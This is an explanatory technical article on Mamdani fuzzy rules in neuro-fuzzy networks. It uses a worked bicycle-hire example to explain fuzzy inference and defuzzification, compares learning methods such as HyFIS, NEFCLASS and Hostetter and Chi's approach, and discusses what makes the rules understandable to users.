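# Mamdani-type fuzzy rules in neuro-fuzzy networks: whether they let users understand a model's predictions

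## How a Mamdani fuzzy system turns inputs into a prediction

A neuro-fuzzy network is a neural network whose nodes represent IF-THEN rules that use everyday words. After training, its makers can print it as a list of sentences, such as "IF temperature is warm AND wind is calm THEN demand is high". The two techniques are combined because each is strong where the other is weak. Abraham writes in *Intelligent Systems* that a fuzzy rule system easily takes in an expert's knowledge and is open to interpretation but is hard to train, while a neural network learns well but spreads what it has learned across its weights.

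Mamdani rules, named after the engineer Ebrahim Mamdani, are one type of fuzzy rule. They have words in both the condition and the conclusion, and people usually mean these rules when they call a fuzzy model understandable. Improta, Mazzella and colleagues (2019), in *Fuzzy logic–based clinical decision support system for the evaluation of renal function*, used them in a system for following kidney-transplant patients because, they wrote, the rules let designers describe expertise in a "more intuitive, more human-like manner". Reading the rules may not be enough to understand the model's predictions, since it takes a fair amount of arithmetic to get from the rules to a number. The dispute about these models is hard to follow for anyone who has not done that arithmetic once.

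The mathematics of fuzzy systems predates neuro-fuzzy networks. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, proposed a way to calculate with classes that have no exact boundary, such as the class of tall men. In 1974, Mamdani and a doctoral student at Queen Mary College in London, S. Assilian, used it to run a small steam engine from rules that a person had written in words. Gaines and Shaw (1985), in *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems*, report that this happened almost by accident. Mamdani and Assilian had wanted a controller that would learn from scratch, but the engine ran out of water before the controller learned anything, so they wrote some verbal rules to give it a start. The rules compared well with a conventional controller tuned for best performance, and further learning made them worse.

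### Fuzzy sets, labels and partitions

A fuzzy set contains each value to a degree between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either contains it or does not. The membership function is the curve that gives the degree for every value. One of Zadeh's examples was the set of numbers much greater than 1, to which 5 belongs with degree 0.01, 10 with degree 0.2, 100 with degree 0.95, and 500 with degree 1. Zadeh called a curve like this "precise, albeit subjective". Nothing about the number 10 makes 0.2 the right degree, so another person could draw the curve differently, but once it is drawn, every later calculation uses its values as exact.

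A degree of membership measures how well a word fits a value. It is not a probability, although both run from 0 to 1. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that tomorrow will be warmer than 20 °C, the uncertainty is about an outcome that tomorrow's temperature will resolve. But if a thermometer shows 24 °C, and 24 °C is "warm" to degree 0.6, the temperature is already known and the 0.6 measures only how well "warm" describes it. Zadeh attributed this kind of imprecision to the lack of a sharp criterion for membership, not to chance.

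Take an invented bicycle-hire stand whose owner wants to predict the number of hires, from 0 to 100, from the temperature and the wind. The fuzzy sets for temperature are triangles, which three numbers describe: where the degree leaves 0, where it peaks at 1, and where it returns to 0. "Warm" is the triangle (10, 20, 30) and "hot" is (20, 30, 40), in degrees Celsius. For wind, "calm" falls in a straight line from 1 at 0 km/h to 0 at 20 km/h, and "windy" rises from 0 to 1 over the same stretch. On a day with 24 °C and a wind of 5 km/h the degrees are:

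- warm: (30 − 24) / 10 = 0.6
- hot: (24 − 20) / 10 = 0.4
- calm: 1 − 5/20 = 0.75
- windy: 5/20 = 0.25

So the day is rather warm and somewhat hot at once, and nobody has to decide which.

The words "warm", "hot", "calm" and "windy" are linguistic labels, and a variable that takes such words as its values is a linguistic variable. Lee (1990), in *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems*, a survey of fuzzy controllers, gives the example of a vehicle's speed: "slow" covers speeds below about 40 mph, "moderate" those close to 55, and "fast" those above about 70. The calculation uses only the curves, so the labels are only for the people who read the rules. If the owner of the bicycle stand renamed "warm" to "set 1", every prediction would stay the same.

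The fuzzy sets that together cover the range of one variable form its fuzzy partition. A partition is strong when the degrees add up to 1 at every value. Calm and windy form a strong partition because the degree of windy rises by as much as the degree of calm falls. Warm and hot add up to 1 only between 20 and 30 °C. At 15 °C the day is warm to degree 0.5 and belongs to no other set, so a working model would need a "cool" set below this range and another set above it. The example stays between 20 and 30 °C, where two sets are enough. Demand also has a strong partition. "Low" falls from 1 at 0 hires to 0 at 50, "medium" is the triangle (0, 50, 100), and "high" rises from 0 at 50 hires to 1 at 100.

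Neighbouring sets overlap by design, so some values belong to both. The overlap lets a prediction change gradually with the weather, whereas sharp categories would make it jump at a boundary. The designer chooses how much overlap to allow. Improta and colleagues took the thresholds for their curves from the clinicians of a nephrology department in Naples and agreed the extent of the overlap with them, so the words and the curves in their system came from the same people.

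### The rule base

The bicycle model has four rules:

- IF temperature is warm AND wind is calm THEN demand is high.
- IF temperature is hot AND wind is calm THEN demand is medium.
- IF temperature is warm AND wind is windy THEN demand is medium.
- IF temperature is hot AND wind is windy THEN demand is low.

The four rules describe people who like to cycle on warm, still days and are put off by both heat and wind. Together, these rules make up the rule base. The model also needs the curves that define the labels, so a printout of the rules alone leaves out part of the model. *Interpretability Improvements to Find the Balance Interpretability-Accuracy in Fuzzy Modeling*, by Casillas, Cordón and colleagues, calls the curves the "data base" and uses "knowledge base" for the rules and curves together.

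An expert can write the rules by hand, or a learning procedure can extract them from data, as in a neuro-fuzzy network. The steam engine's rules were written by hand. Assilian's thesis on that project, *Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems*, describes imagining the engine's possible states divided into regions and writing down what a human operator would do in each. The first version had eleven rules for the heater and eleven for the throttle. Under one heater rule, the controller cut the heat by a large amount if the pressure was far too high and not already falling at a medium or fast rate.

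The order of the rules makes no difference, because the system evaluates all of them on every input and each contributes to the degree that its condition holds. Assilian saw an advantage in this, since one could add or delete a rule without rearranging the rest, and a situation that no rule described exactly would still partly match rules for similar situations. Rule overlap means that two or more rules fire on the same input. It is normal in the bicycle model, where all four rules fire at 24 °C and 5 km/h.

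### From 24 °C and 5 km/h to a number

The calculation starts from exact readings. Lee notes that most fuzzy controllers treat a measurement as a single point. The fuzziness therefore comes only from the sets, and looking up the four membership degrees above completes this first step.

The system then computes each rule's firing strength, the degree to which the input satisfies the rule's condition. If the condition joins two parts with AND, a Mamdani system takes the smaller of the degrees to which the input satisfies each part.

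| Condition | Degrees | Firing strength | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm AND calm | 0.6 and 0.75 | 0.6 | high |
| hot AND calm | 0.4 and 0.75 | 0.4 | medium |
| warm AND windy | 0.6 and 0.25 | 0.25 | medium |
| hot AND windy | 0.4 and 0.25 | 0.25 | low |

Zadeh defined the intersection of two fuzzy sets by taking the minimum of their membership degrees, and showed that this gives the largest fuzzy set contained in both. A rule therefore fires at the degree of the weaker part of its condition, and the stronger part can fall to that degree without changing the result. With warm at 0.6, the wind could rise from 5 to 8 km/h, lowering calm from 0.75 to 0.6, and the warm-and-calm rule would still fire at 0.6. Some designers multiply the degrees instead, which would give this rule 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 at 5 km/h. Zadeh also defined this product, which is never larger than the minimum.

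The system then cuts off the top of the fuzzy set in each rule's conclusion at the height of that rule's firing strength. The curve for high demand climbs from 0 at 50 hires to 1 at 100. The warm-and-calm rule clips it at 0.6, so it climbs until 80 hires and stays flat from 80 to 100. The hot-and-calm rule clips medium at 0.4, which leaves a plateau from 20 to 80 hires. The warm-and-windy rule also concludes medium but clips it at 0.25, and the hot-and-windy rule clips low at 0.25. Each rule's output at this stage is a shape rather than a number.

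To combine the shapes, the system overlays them and keeps the highest value at every point. This maximum is Zadeh's definition of a union. The warm-and-windy rule's medium shape, at height 0.25, lies entirely under the medium shape at height 0.4, so deleting that rule would not change this day's prediction.

The resulting outline rises in steps. It is at 0.25 from 0 to 12.5 hires, where the curve for low demand is highest, then follows the curve for medium demand up to 0.4 at 20 hires. It stays at 0.4 until 70 hires, where the curve for high demand rises above it, then follows that curve up to 0.6 at 80 and stays there until 100.

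The last step, defuzzification, reduces the outline to one number. The usual choice is the centroid. *Defuzzification Methods*, a demonstration for the Matlab software's fuzzy-logic toolbox, explains it by imagining the area under the outline as a plate of even density: the centroid is the point along the axis where the plate would balance. In symbols, with μ(y) for the height of the outline at y hires,

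centroid = ∫ y μ(y) dy / ∫ μ(y) dy

Because the outline consists of straight lines, one can find its balance point without integrating. One can cut the shape into five strips, multiply each strip's area by the horizontal position of its balance point, add up the products and divide by the total area. A flat strip balances at its middle, while a sloping strip of width w, with height a on the left and b on the right, balances at a distance of w(a + 2b) / (3(a + b)) from its left edge.

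| Hires | Height | Area | Balance point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12.5 | 0.25 | 3.125 | 6.25 | 19.53 |
| 12.5 to 20 | 0.25 rising to 0.4 | 2.4375 | 16.54 | 40.31 |
| 20 to 70 | 0.4 | 20 | 45 | 900.00 |
| 70 to 80 | 0.4 rising to 0.6 | 5 | 75.33 | 376.67 |
| 80 to 100 | 0.6 | 12 | 90 | 1,080.00 |
| Total | | 42.5625 | | 2,416.51 |

The prediction is 2,416.51 / 42.5625 = 56.8 hires.

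We can check this result roughly by taking the height of the outline at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, multiplying each height by its position, and dividing the sum of the products by the sum of the heights. This gives 272.5 / 4.7 = 58.0. Steps of five hires give 57.4, and the result approaches 56.8 as the steps shrink. Programs commonly compute the centroid as a sum like this, and Improta and colleagues also write it this way.

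The centroid cannot reach the ends of the scale. At 20 °C with no wind, only the warm-and-calm rule fires, and it fires at full strength, so the outline is the whole triangle for high demand. That triangle's centroid is at 83.3, so the model cannot predict 100 hires in any weather. At the other end, its prediction never falls below 16.7.

The centroid is also only one of several options; the Matlab demonstration lists five. Assilian's steam engine controller instead took the action at the highest peak of the combined shape, or at the middle of the plateau if the top was flat. In the bicycle example, the top is a plateau from 80 to 100 hires, so this method predicts 90. The same four rules and curves can therefore give 57 or 90 hires for the same day, depending on a setting that isn't stated in the rules.

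### Mamdani and Takagi-Sugeno rules

Takagi and Sugeno introduced the main alternative in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control* (1985). They kept the fuzzy condition but replaced the conclusion with a linear formula in the inputs, and tried the method on a water-cleaning process and a steelworks converter. A Takagi-Sugeno rule for the bicycle stand might be "IF temperature is warm AND wind is calm THEN hires = 20 + 3 × temperature − 2 × wind", which gives 82 hires at 24 °C and 5 km/h. The prediction is the average of the numbers from all the rules, weighted by firing strength.

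In the simplest version the formula is a constant. Put 100 in place of "high", 50 in place of "medium" and 0 in place of "low", and the four rules give

(0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.25 × 0) / (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 92.5 / 1.5 = 61.7 hires.

This method averages a few numbers instead of clipping shapes and finding the centre of their combined area. MathWorks, the company that makes Matlab, says in its documentation that the practical advantage is less computation. The two methods also differ in how they handle rules that agree. The warm-and-windy rule had no effect on the Mamdani result, but it changes the average here, which would be 64 without it.

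Casillas and colleagues also call Mamdani-type systems "linguistic", partly because all the rules share one set of labels. "Medium" in the hot-and-calm rule refers to the same curve as "medium" in the warm-and-windy rule, so a reader has to learn the word only once to understand it throughout the rule base. They contrast this with what they call approximate systems, whose rules have the same form, IF X is A THEN Y is B, but each rule has its own fuzzy sets for A and B. Casillas and colleagues hold that people cannot interpret these sets.

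They think the formula in the conclusion of a Takagi-Sugeno rule obscures what the rule recommends, in exchange for a closer fit to the data. The textbook chapter *Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Systems* also counts it as a drawback that these systems are less intuitive than Mamdani ones. However, IEEE's *Takagi-Sugeno model*, a short reference article, credits the model with retaining the interpretability of fuzzy rule bases. Part of the disagreement may come from focusing on different halves of the rule, since Mamdani and Takagi-Sugeno rules both state the condition in words.

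Casillas and colleagues find a constant as a rule's conclusion easier to interpret than a polynomial but harder than a label, because each rule may have its own number, and the rules then no longer share a vocabulary for the output. The case for labels is less clear against constants than against formulas. "THEN hires = 100" is easy to understand, while a reader of "THEN demand is high" has to know the curve for "high" and the defuzzification method to work out how many hires it means.

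### Three senses of "understand"

Casillas and colleagues define interpretability as a fuzzy model's capability to express the behaviour of a system in an understandable way. They call it a subjective property that depends mainly on the model's structure, the number of inputs, rules and linguistic terms, and the shape of the fuzzy sets. An engineer can count or inspect all of these without consulting users, but whether a model is understandable depends on the person trying to understand it. Separate names for these two things are helpful because people easily confuse them when arguing about fuzzy rules.

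Readability is how easily a person can read the text of a rule base. The four bicycle rules are readable because they are short and use common words, and because each makes sense without the others. A rule base with two hundred rules of nine conditions each would be hard to read, even if its predictions were good.

Reported understanding is what people say about how well they understand a model, such as telling an interviewer that the rules are clear or rating their understanding five out of seven. These reports are evidence of people's impressions, which matter in their own right because people may use them to decide whether to use a model.

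Comprehension is a person's ability, shown in a test, to say what the model will output, why, or what would change it. For the bicycle stand, a tester might ask roughly how many hires the model predicts at 24 °C and 5 km/h, which of the four rules raises the prediction, or what happens if the wind doubles to 10 km/h. Each question has a right answer. For the last one, calm and windy both become 0.5, which changes the clipped shapes and lowers the prediction from 56.8 to 51.8. A person might find the rules readable, sincerely say they understand them, and still answer "about 90" to the first question because they took "high" literally. Someone else with the curves and a calculator could answer every question correctly and still find the rules tedious to read.

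Assilian came close to understanding why the steam engine's fuzzy controller behaved as it did. The pressure reached its target well enough but then wandered around it, and Assilian traced the problem to three heater rules. The worst of them specified no action when the pressure was just off target and moving slowly, even if it was moving the wrong way. Assilian corrected the three rules and added four more. Assilian had written the rules, and found the fault using a program that recorded, for every action the controller took, the combined fuzzy shape and the rules that had contributed to it. A user who receives only the printed rules has neither of these advantages.

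## How a neuro-fuzzy network learns its rules and how they are read out

In the bicycle model, a person chose the labels, drew the membership functions and wrote the rules. A neuro-fuzzy network learns some or all of these from data, such as the stand's records of past days. *Hybrid Neuro-Fuzzy Inference Systems and Their Applications for On-line Adaptive Learning* (Kim and Kasabov, 1999) divides this into structural learning, which determines the model's labels and rules, and parametric learning, which adjusts its numbers, mainly the position and width of each membership function.

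### The layers of the network

HyFIS, the network that Kim and Kasabov propose, has five layers of nodes. The layers correspond to the steps that turned 24 °C and 5 km/h into a number of hires.

| Layer | Nodes | In the bicycle model | Numbers that training can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inputs | temperature, wind | none |
| 2 | Input labels | warm, hot, calm, windy | centre and width of each curve |
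| 3 | Rule conditions | the four combinations | none |
| 4 | Output labels | low, medium, high | centre and width of each curve |
| 5 | Output | number of hires | none |

The node for the warm-and-calm rule has one link from "warm" and one from "calm", and it takes the smaller of the two membership degrees. To print the rule, a program follows the links from this node back to the input labels and forward to the output label. The centres and widths in layers 2 and 4 are the membership parameters. Unlike the weights of an ordinary neural network, they have units. The centre of "warm" is a temperature, and the centre of "high" is a number of hires.

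HyFIS uses bell-shaped curves instead of triangles. The degree to which a value x belongs to a set is

exp(−(x − c)² / σ²)

where c is the centre and σ sets the width. With c = 20 °C and σ = 5.6 °C, a temperature of 24 °C is warm to degree 0.6, as before. A bell curve never quite reaches zero, though. Even 35 °C is warm to degree 0.0008, so every rule fires at least slightly on every input.

The last layer also simplifies the defuzzification. It averages the centres of the output labels, weighting each by its width and by the firing strength of the strongest rule that leads to it:

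prediction = Σ yₖσₖcₖ / Σ yₖσₖ

Here yₖ is that firing strength for label k. If the shapes have equal widths and centres at 0, 50 and 100 hires, the firing strengths from the earlier example give a prediction of (0.25 × 0 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100) / 1.25 = 64 hires. Clipping the shapes and finding their balance point gave 56.8 hires from the same four sentences.

Each link from a rule to its conclusion also has a weight, which Kim and Kasabov call a certainty factor. The network multiplies the rule's firing strength by the square of this weight. If the warm-and-calm rule had a weight of 0.5, its strength would drop from 0.6 to 0.15 and the prediction from 64 to 44 hires. Readers who see the rules without the weights may assume that all four count equally.

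Some early designs also put learnable weights on the links between labels and rules. In *Neuro-fuzzy Systems*, a short history of the field, Nauck and Nürnberger (2013) describe ARIC, a 1992 controller whose training changed the fuzzy sets indirectly by changing such weights. They report that this later proved to cause problems in interpreting the result. Suppose training put a weight of 0.5 on the link from "warm" to the warm-and-calm rule. A day of 24 °C would then be warm to degree 0.3 in that rule and to degree 0.6 in the warm-and-windy rule, although both rules use the word "warm".

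In NEFCON, a Mamdani controller that Nauck proposed in 1994, links carry fuzzy sets instead of numbers. All links that stand for the same label share one set, so the label means the same thing in every rule. Nauck and Nürnberger think NEFCON was probably the first neuro-fuzzy system in which this sharing was intended to keep the rules interpretable.

### Reading rules out and extracting them afterwards

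The rules of a network like HyFIS exist throughout training, so they can be read directly from the network. One can also train an ordinary neural network and extract rules afterwards, and the two kinds of rule base may look identical. Hostetter and Chi (2025), in *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for the Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks*, describe the usual extraction method, in which a researcher observes which outputs the network gives for which inputs and derives fuzzy rules that behave similarly. These rules usually only approximate the network. Some networks can be converted exactly, but Hostetter and Chi warn that the number of rules may then grow exponentially, or that the rules may violate the normal conventions of fuzzy logic.

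A comprehension test on extracted rules measures how well someone understands the rules, so a person could work out every prediction correctly from them and still be wrong about the network wherever its predictions differ from those of the rules. This cannot happen when the rules are themselves the model, provided the reader also has the curves, the weights and the defuzzification method.

Radial basis function networks are a borderline case. Each hidden node responds most strongly to inputs near a certain point. For the bicycle stand, one node might respond most strongly to days around 24 °C and 5 km/h, and noticeably to days within an ellipse around that point. A program can turn the node into a rule by projecting the ellipse onto the two axes, which gives one fuzzy set for temperature and one for wind. But Nauck and Nürnberger point out that if AND takes the minimum of the degrees of membership,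 the rule covers the smallest box that contains the ellipse. About a fifth of that box lies outside the ellipse, so in its corners the rule would fire on days to which the node hardly responds. The rule and the node agree exactly only if AND multiplies the degrees of membership and the ellipse's axes are parallel to the temperature and wind axes.

### Creating rules from rows of data

HyFIS creates its rules with a simple method that Wang and Mendel published in 1992. The user chooses how many labels each variable has. The program spaces the labels' curves evenly, so that every value belongs to some label to a degree of at least 0.5. It then goes through the data once and makes one rule from each row.

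Suppose the stand's records contain these two days:

| Day | Temperature | Wind | Hires | Degree of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 °C, 5 km/h, 85 hires | warm, 0.6 | calm, 0.75 | high, 0.7 | 0.315 |
| 16 °C, 8 km/h, 60 hires | warm, 0.6 | calm, 0.6 | medium, 0.8 | 0.288 |

For each value, the program picks the label with the highest degree. For 24 °C, that is "warm". The 85 hires are high to degree (85 − 50) / 50 = 0.7 and medium to degree 0.3, so it picks "high". On the second day, 16 °C is warm to degree 0.6. It would be cool only to degree 0.4 if a "cool" set completed the partition, so the program picks "warm" again. The first row gives the rule "IF temperature is warm AND wind is calm THEN demand is high", and the second gives a rule with the same condition but the conclusion "demand is medium".

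A rule base of this kind can hold only one of these two rules. The program multiplies the degrees in each row, which gives 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.315 for the first rule and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.288 for the second. It keeps the first rule because its product is larger.

A slightly different count would have changed this rule. If the stand had hired out 80 bicycles on the first day instead of 85, the degree of "high" would have been 0.6, the product would have been 0.27, and the rule base would contain the rule that warm, calm days bring medium demand. A single unusual day can distort the rules more. If the stand had been closed for a public holiday on a windless day of exactly 20 °C, that row would be warm, calm and low, each to degree 1, so its rule would have a degree of 1 and beat any other rule with the same condition. The printed rule "IF temperature is warm AND wind is calm THEN demand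 is low" would be readable but would describe only that holiday.

The method does limit the number of rules. ANFIS, the best-known network for Takagi-Sugeno rules, instead makes a rule from every combination of labels. A standard wine dataset has 13 measurements for each of 178 wines. With three labels per measurement, there are 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, possible combinations, while going through the rows yields at most 178 rules.

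### HyFIS: moving the curves by gradient descent

Once HyFIS has its rules, it tunes the centre and width of each curve by gradient descent. It calculates how a slight change in each number would affect the prediction error, then moves the number a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

On the day with 85 hires, the network above predicts 64, an error of 21. With equal widths, each output label's centre moves in proportion to its share of the total firing strength, which is 0.48 for "high", 0.32 for "medium" and 0.2 for "low". At a learning rate of 0.1, the centre of "high" moves from 100 to 101.0 hires, that of "medium" from 50 to 50.7 and that of "low" from 0 to 0.4. The prediction rises to 64.8. The wording of the rules stays the same, although "high" is now centred on a value outside the scale. After many such steps, a curve can stop matching the ordinary meaning of its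 label.

The correction also reaches the input labels. Only the weaker part of a condition sets the firing strength, so the warm-and-calm rule's share of this day's correction adjusts "warm" but not "calm". Kim and Kasabov also keep the centre of each input label between the centres of its neighbours, so "warm" cannot move past "hot".

In a free implementation for the statistics language R, training changes only the mean and variance of each of these bell curves, according to R Documentation's *HyFIS*.

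Kim and Kasabov tested HyFIS on well-known data from a gas furnace. The task was to predict the carbon dioxide in the outlet gas from its previous value and the methane flow four time steps earlier. Each variable had five labels, from "very small" to "very large". Kim and Kasabov used 200 of the 292 rows for training and the other 92 for testing. To show that a network can combine rules from data with rules that a person states in words, they built one version from the 200 training rows, one from two stated rules, and one from both. Neither source of rules was accurate enough alone, and they report an error of 0.0588 on the test rows at that stage, compared with 0.0205 for the combined version.

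However, the two stated rules came from the same 92 rows that were used for the test, so the combined network had information about the test data that the version built from the 200 rows lacked. The experiment shows that one can add a rule by hand and continue training, which is convenient, but it provides little evidence of how much an expert's own rule would have improved the predictions.

### NEFCLASS: choosing the best rules and moving shared curves

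Nauck and Kruse introduced NEFCLASS in 1995, and an explicit aim was to keep its rule bases small and interpretable. It sorts cases into classes instead of predicting a number. For the bicycle stand, the classes might be quiet, ordinary and busy days, and a rule would read "IF temperature is warm AND wind is calm THEN the day is busy".

This makes the last part of the calculation much shorter, because there are no shapes to clip and no balance point to find. In the classifier of this kind that *Automatically Determine Initial Fuzzy Partitions* describes, each class receives the firing strength of the strongest rule that points to it, and the class with the highest value is the prediction. At 24 °C and 5 km/h, "busy" gets 0.6, "ordinary" 0.4 and "quiet" 0.25, so the answer is "busy", and one can name the rule that produced it. If a measurement is missing, the classifier treats every condition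 on it as fully satisfied. With a broken wind gauge, the warm-and-calm rule and the warm-and-windy rule would both fire at 0.6, and the classifier could not separate a busy day from an ordinary one.

Like HyFIS, NEFCLASS starts by going through the data, finding the best-matching label for each value in a row, and turning each new combination of labels into the condition of a rule. It differs in how it decides what to keep. Nauck and Nürnberger say it extends Wang and Mendel's method with a measure of how well a rule performs. Such a measure can draw on many rows, which protects against the holiday problem. If the warm-and-calm condition fires at 0.6 on each of ten busy days and at 1 on the holiday, the total support is 6 for "busy" and 1 for "quiet".

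The user sets a maximum number of rules and chooses how NEFCLASS selects them. It can keep the first rules it finds, the best rules overall, or an equal number of the best rules for each class. This choice affects which classes the printout covers. If only five days in a year were quiet, the best rules overall might all concern busy and ordinary days, and the printout would have no rule for quiet ones.

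Training then shifts the curves and widens or narrows them. If the warm-and-calm rule should fire more strongly on the day with 24 °C, one step might change "warm" from the triangle (10, 20, 30) to (10, 21, 32), which raises the degree of 24 °C from 0.6 to 0.73. All rules share the curve for "warm", so the warm-and-windy rule changes too. The partition is also no longer strong, because 24 °C is now warm to degree 0.73 and hot to degree 0.4. The user can constrain training so that the sets keep their order, neighbours keep overlapping, or the degrees always add up to 1. Under the last constraint, "hot" would have to move along with "warm". After training, NEFCLASS prunes the rule base.

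The steps follow a rule of thumb, since NEFCLASS does not calculate a gradient. Gradient descent works best when every part of the calculation is smooth, but the minimum and maximum in a Mamdani system have kinks. Nauck and Nürnberger say that many networks that predict numbers use Takagi-Sugeno rules because these are easier to train with gradient descent. They add that NEFPROX, a close relative of NEFCLASS that predicts numbers with Mamdani rules, is typically less accurate than ANFIS. Nauck developed both NEFCLASS and NEFPROX, so this comparison goes against his own interest.

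The starting position of the curves also matters, because training adjusts them from there. By default, NEFCLASS divides the range of each variable into intervals of equal width. *A Synergistic Approach to Enhance the Accuracy-interpretability Trade-off of the NECLASS Classifier*, by Yousefi, Hamilton-Wright and Obimbo, looks for an alternative for skewed data, in which most values crowd together at one end. One option is to put the same number of rows in each interval. If most recorded days at the bicycle stand had a wind below 6 km/h, "windy" might then begin at 6 km/h. This could help the classifier, but "windy" would mean "windier than most days on record", and a reader who did not know that would picture a stronger wind.

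### HyFIS and NEFCLASS on the same data

HyFIS and NEFCLASS reflect different priorities. Ouifak, Idri and colleagues (2022) compared them on two medical datasets in *Performance-Interpretability Tradeoff of Mamdani Neuro-Fuzzy Classifiers for Medical Data*. HyFIS performed better, but they judged NEFCLASS to have the better overall balance because they found it more interpretable and less complicated, and it still performed well.

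This result is plausible given how the two systems learn. HyFIS keeps a rule for every condition that appears in the data and assigns its rules certainty weights. NEFCLASS chooses a limited number of rules and then prunes them. A larger rule base can capture finer patterns, which helps prediction, but it also gives users more rules to read.

But "more interpretable" has a narrow meaning in comparisons like this. Researchers comparing neuro-fuzzy classifiers on medical data have scored interpretability by counting rules and membership functions. By that measure, a model with nine rules and six membership functions is more interpretable than one with twenty-five rules and ten membership functions, regardless of what the labels mean or who reads them. The count is a reasonable proxy for how readable the rules are, but not for whether users understand them.

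### Clustering first and naming last

HyFIS and NEFCLASS start with labels and then adjust the curves that define them. A method that Paiva and Dourado developed at the University of Coimbra chooses the labels last, after it has found groups in the data, made a rule from each group, and tuned the rules.

The clustering step treats every row as a possible centre of a group and scores it by how many other rows lie close to it. The row with the highest score becomes the first centre. The program then lowers the scores of the rows around it, so that the next centre comes from another part of the data. It repeats this until no row scores well. Each centre becomes a rule. A group of bicycle-hire days around 24 °C, 4 km/h and 80 hires gives a rule with one curve centred on each of these values. A second group around 26 °C, 15 km/h and 50 hires gives another rule with its own three curves.

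Training then tunes the curves using backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network. The rules now have the Mamdani form, but they do not share a vocabulary. Temperature has one curve centred on 24 °C and another on 26 °C, each used by only one rule, and no pair of everyday words distinguishes them. Casillas and colleagues would call such a system approximate.

The merging step fixes this. A common measure of the similarity between two fuzzy sets is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If the two temperature curves are the triangles (14, 24, 34) and (16, 26, 36), they share an area of 8.1 and together cover 11.9, so their similarity is 0.68. With a threshold of 0.6, the program would replace them with one triangle, such as (15, 25, 35), and both rules would use it. Once only clearly different sets remain, one can label them from left to right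 as "cool", "warm" and "hot".

The word for each fuzzy set is chosen last, so someone can pick one that fits the curve learned from the data. But merging sets changes the model. A day of 20 °C that belonged to the first triangle to degree 0.6 and to the second to degree 0.4 belongs to the merged one to degree 0.5, so predictions shift each time two sets are merged. A low threshold for merging leaves few words but causes larger shifts, while a high one preserves the trained model, including its near-duplicate sets.

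A network that merges too little can end up with nearly one rule per training example. Sorwar and Abraham, in *DCT Based Texture Classification Using Soft Computing Approach*, classified photographs of textures with EFuNN, a Mamdani network that adds a rule node whenever a new example is too far from all existing ones. They set the sensitivity so high that an example had to be almost identical to an existing rule to join it. The network made 162 rules from 192 training images, each described by 324 numbers. It classified 88% of the test images correctly, slightly more than the 85.4% of an ordinary neural network. EFuNN can combine neighbouring rules into larger groups before printing them, and a reader would need that grouping to understand a rule set this large.

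### Learning the rules and the curves together

All these methods fix the rules first and tune the curves afterwards. If the starting curves are poor, the rules made from them will be poor too, and tuning cannot change a rule's conclusion from "high" to "medium". Hostetter and Chi argue that a network should learn the rules and curves at the same time because they depend so closely on each other.

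Gradient descent works by making small changes to numbers, but a rule either contains a label or does not, so it cannot be moved slightly from "warm" towards "hot". Hostetter and Chi therefore give each possible link between a label and a rule an adjustable score. Suppose that in one rule "warm" has a score of 0.7 and "hot" a score of 0.3. The network uses only "warm" to make a prediction, as a normal rule would. To compute the correction, the training procedure treats the choice as if it had been gradual and adjusts both scores. If "warm" keeps leading to bad predictions, its score falls below that of "hot", and "hot" replaces it in the printed rule. A variant adds random noise to the choice, so that the network sometimes uses "hot" while its score is still lower. Hostetter and Chi note that too much noise can make the structure of the network unstable.

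Their method also adds labels, because it requires every input value to belong to at least one fuzzy set above some minimum degree. In the bicycle example, a day of 12 °C is warm only to degree 0.2, so with a minimum of 0.5 the network would need another set. The program creates one from the running average and spread of the values it has received. It waits before doing so, because adding a set for every unfamiliar value would keep disrupting the rules. Hostetter and Chi call the new labels "vague" symbols, which is apt because the network has a curve for days around 12 °C, but somebody still has to decide to call it "cool".

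They tested the approach on the video game DOOM, where the networks learned to play from images by trial and error. This is a much harder training task than the furnace and wine examples, but the benefit for someone who wants to understand the predictions is less clear. The method can attach fuzzy rules to a convolutional network, which processes images, and the rules' conditions then refer to features that network has computed. A condition such as "IF feature 12 is high" makes sense only to someone who knows what feature 12 responds to. Several of the paper's improvements also concern Takagi-Sugeno networks, whose rules do not have conclusions expressed in words. One improvement sets negligible firing strengths to exactly zero, so that a network with 2,056 rules might use only three for a given input.

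The Fuzzy Rule Reasoner (FRR) is a gradient-based learner for Mamdani rules. According to *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025), it learns the rules without considering every combination of labels and preserves the meaning of the linguistic partitions. The user fixes the number of rules and conditions beforehand. The paper compares FRR with several other methods on ten standard datasets. All the fuzzy methods used the same three sets per variable, "low", "medium" and "high", with boundaries taken from the distribution of the training data.

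On average, FRR classified 81.1% of cases correctly, against 81.8% for CART, a classic method that builds decision trees with sharp boundaries. The gap was much larger on some datasets. FRR did better on wine samples, with 97.2% against 89.9%, and worse on zoo animals, with 66.9% against 95.1%. Learned Mamdani rules can therefore compete with decision trees, but which predicts better depends heavily on the data.

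The same comparison suggests how much moving the curves helps. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues built a fuzzy decision tree, in which each path from the root to a leaf is a rule, and tested it with the standard sets and with sets adjusted to separate the classes better. Their program stores each boundary as a positive distance from the one before it, so "low", "medium" and "high" cannot change places. The adjustment raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 79.7%. Most of that gain came from one artificial dataset, where accuracy rose from 59.9% to 83.7%. On each of the other nine, it changed by about two percentage points or less. If this holds more widely, a designer could often leave the curves where people expect them and lose little accuracy.

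### Turning curves into English sentences

When training produces unnamed curves, a program can also name them. Simiński and Wnuk (2024), in *Automatic Extraction of Linguistic Description from Fuzzy Rule Base*, present free software that converts the rules of a neuro-fuzzy system into English. It describes an ordinary fuzzy set with two words. One gives the set's position on a seven-step scale (micro, tiny, small, medium, large, huge and giant). The other describes how sharp or blurred the set is, from "strictly" through "distinctly", "moderately" and "mildly" to "loosely".

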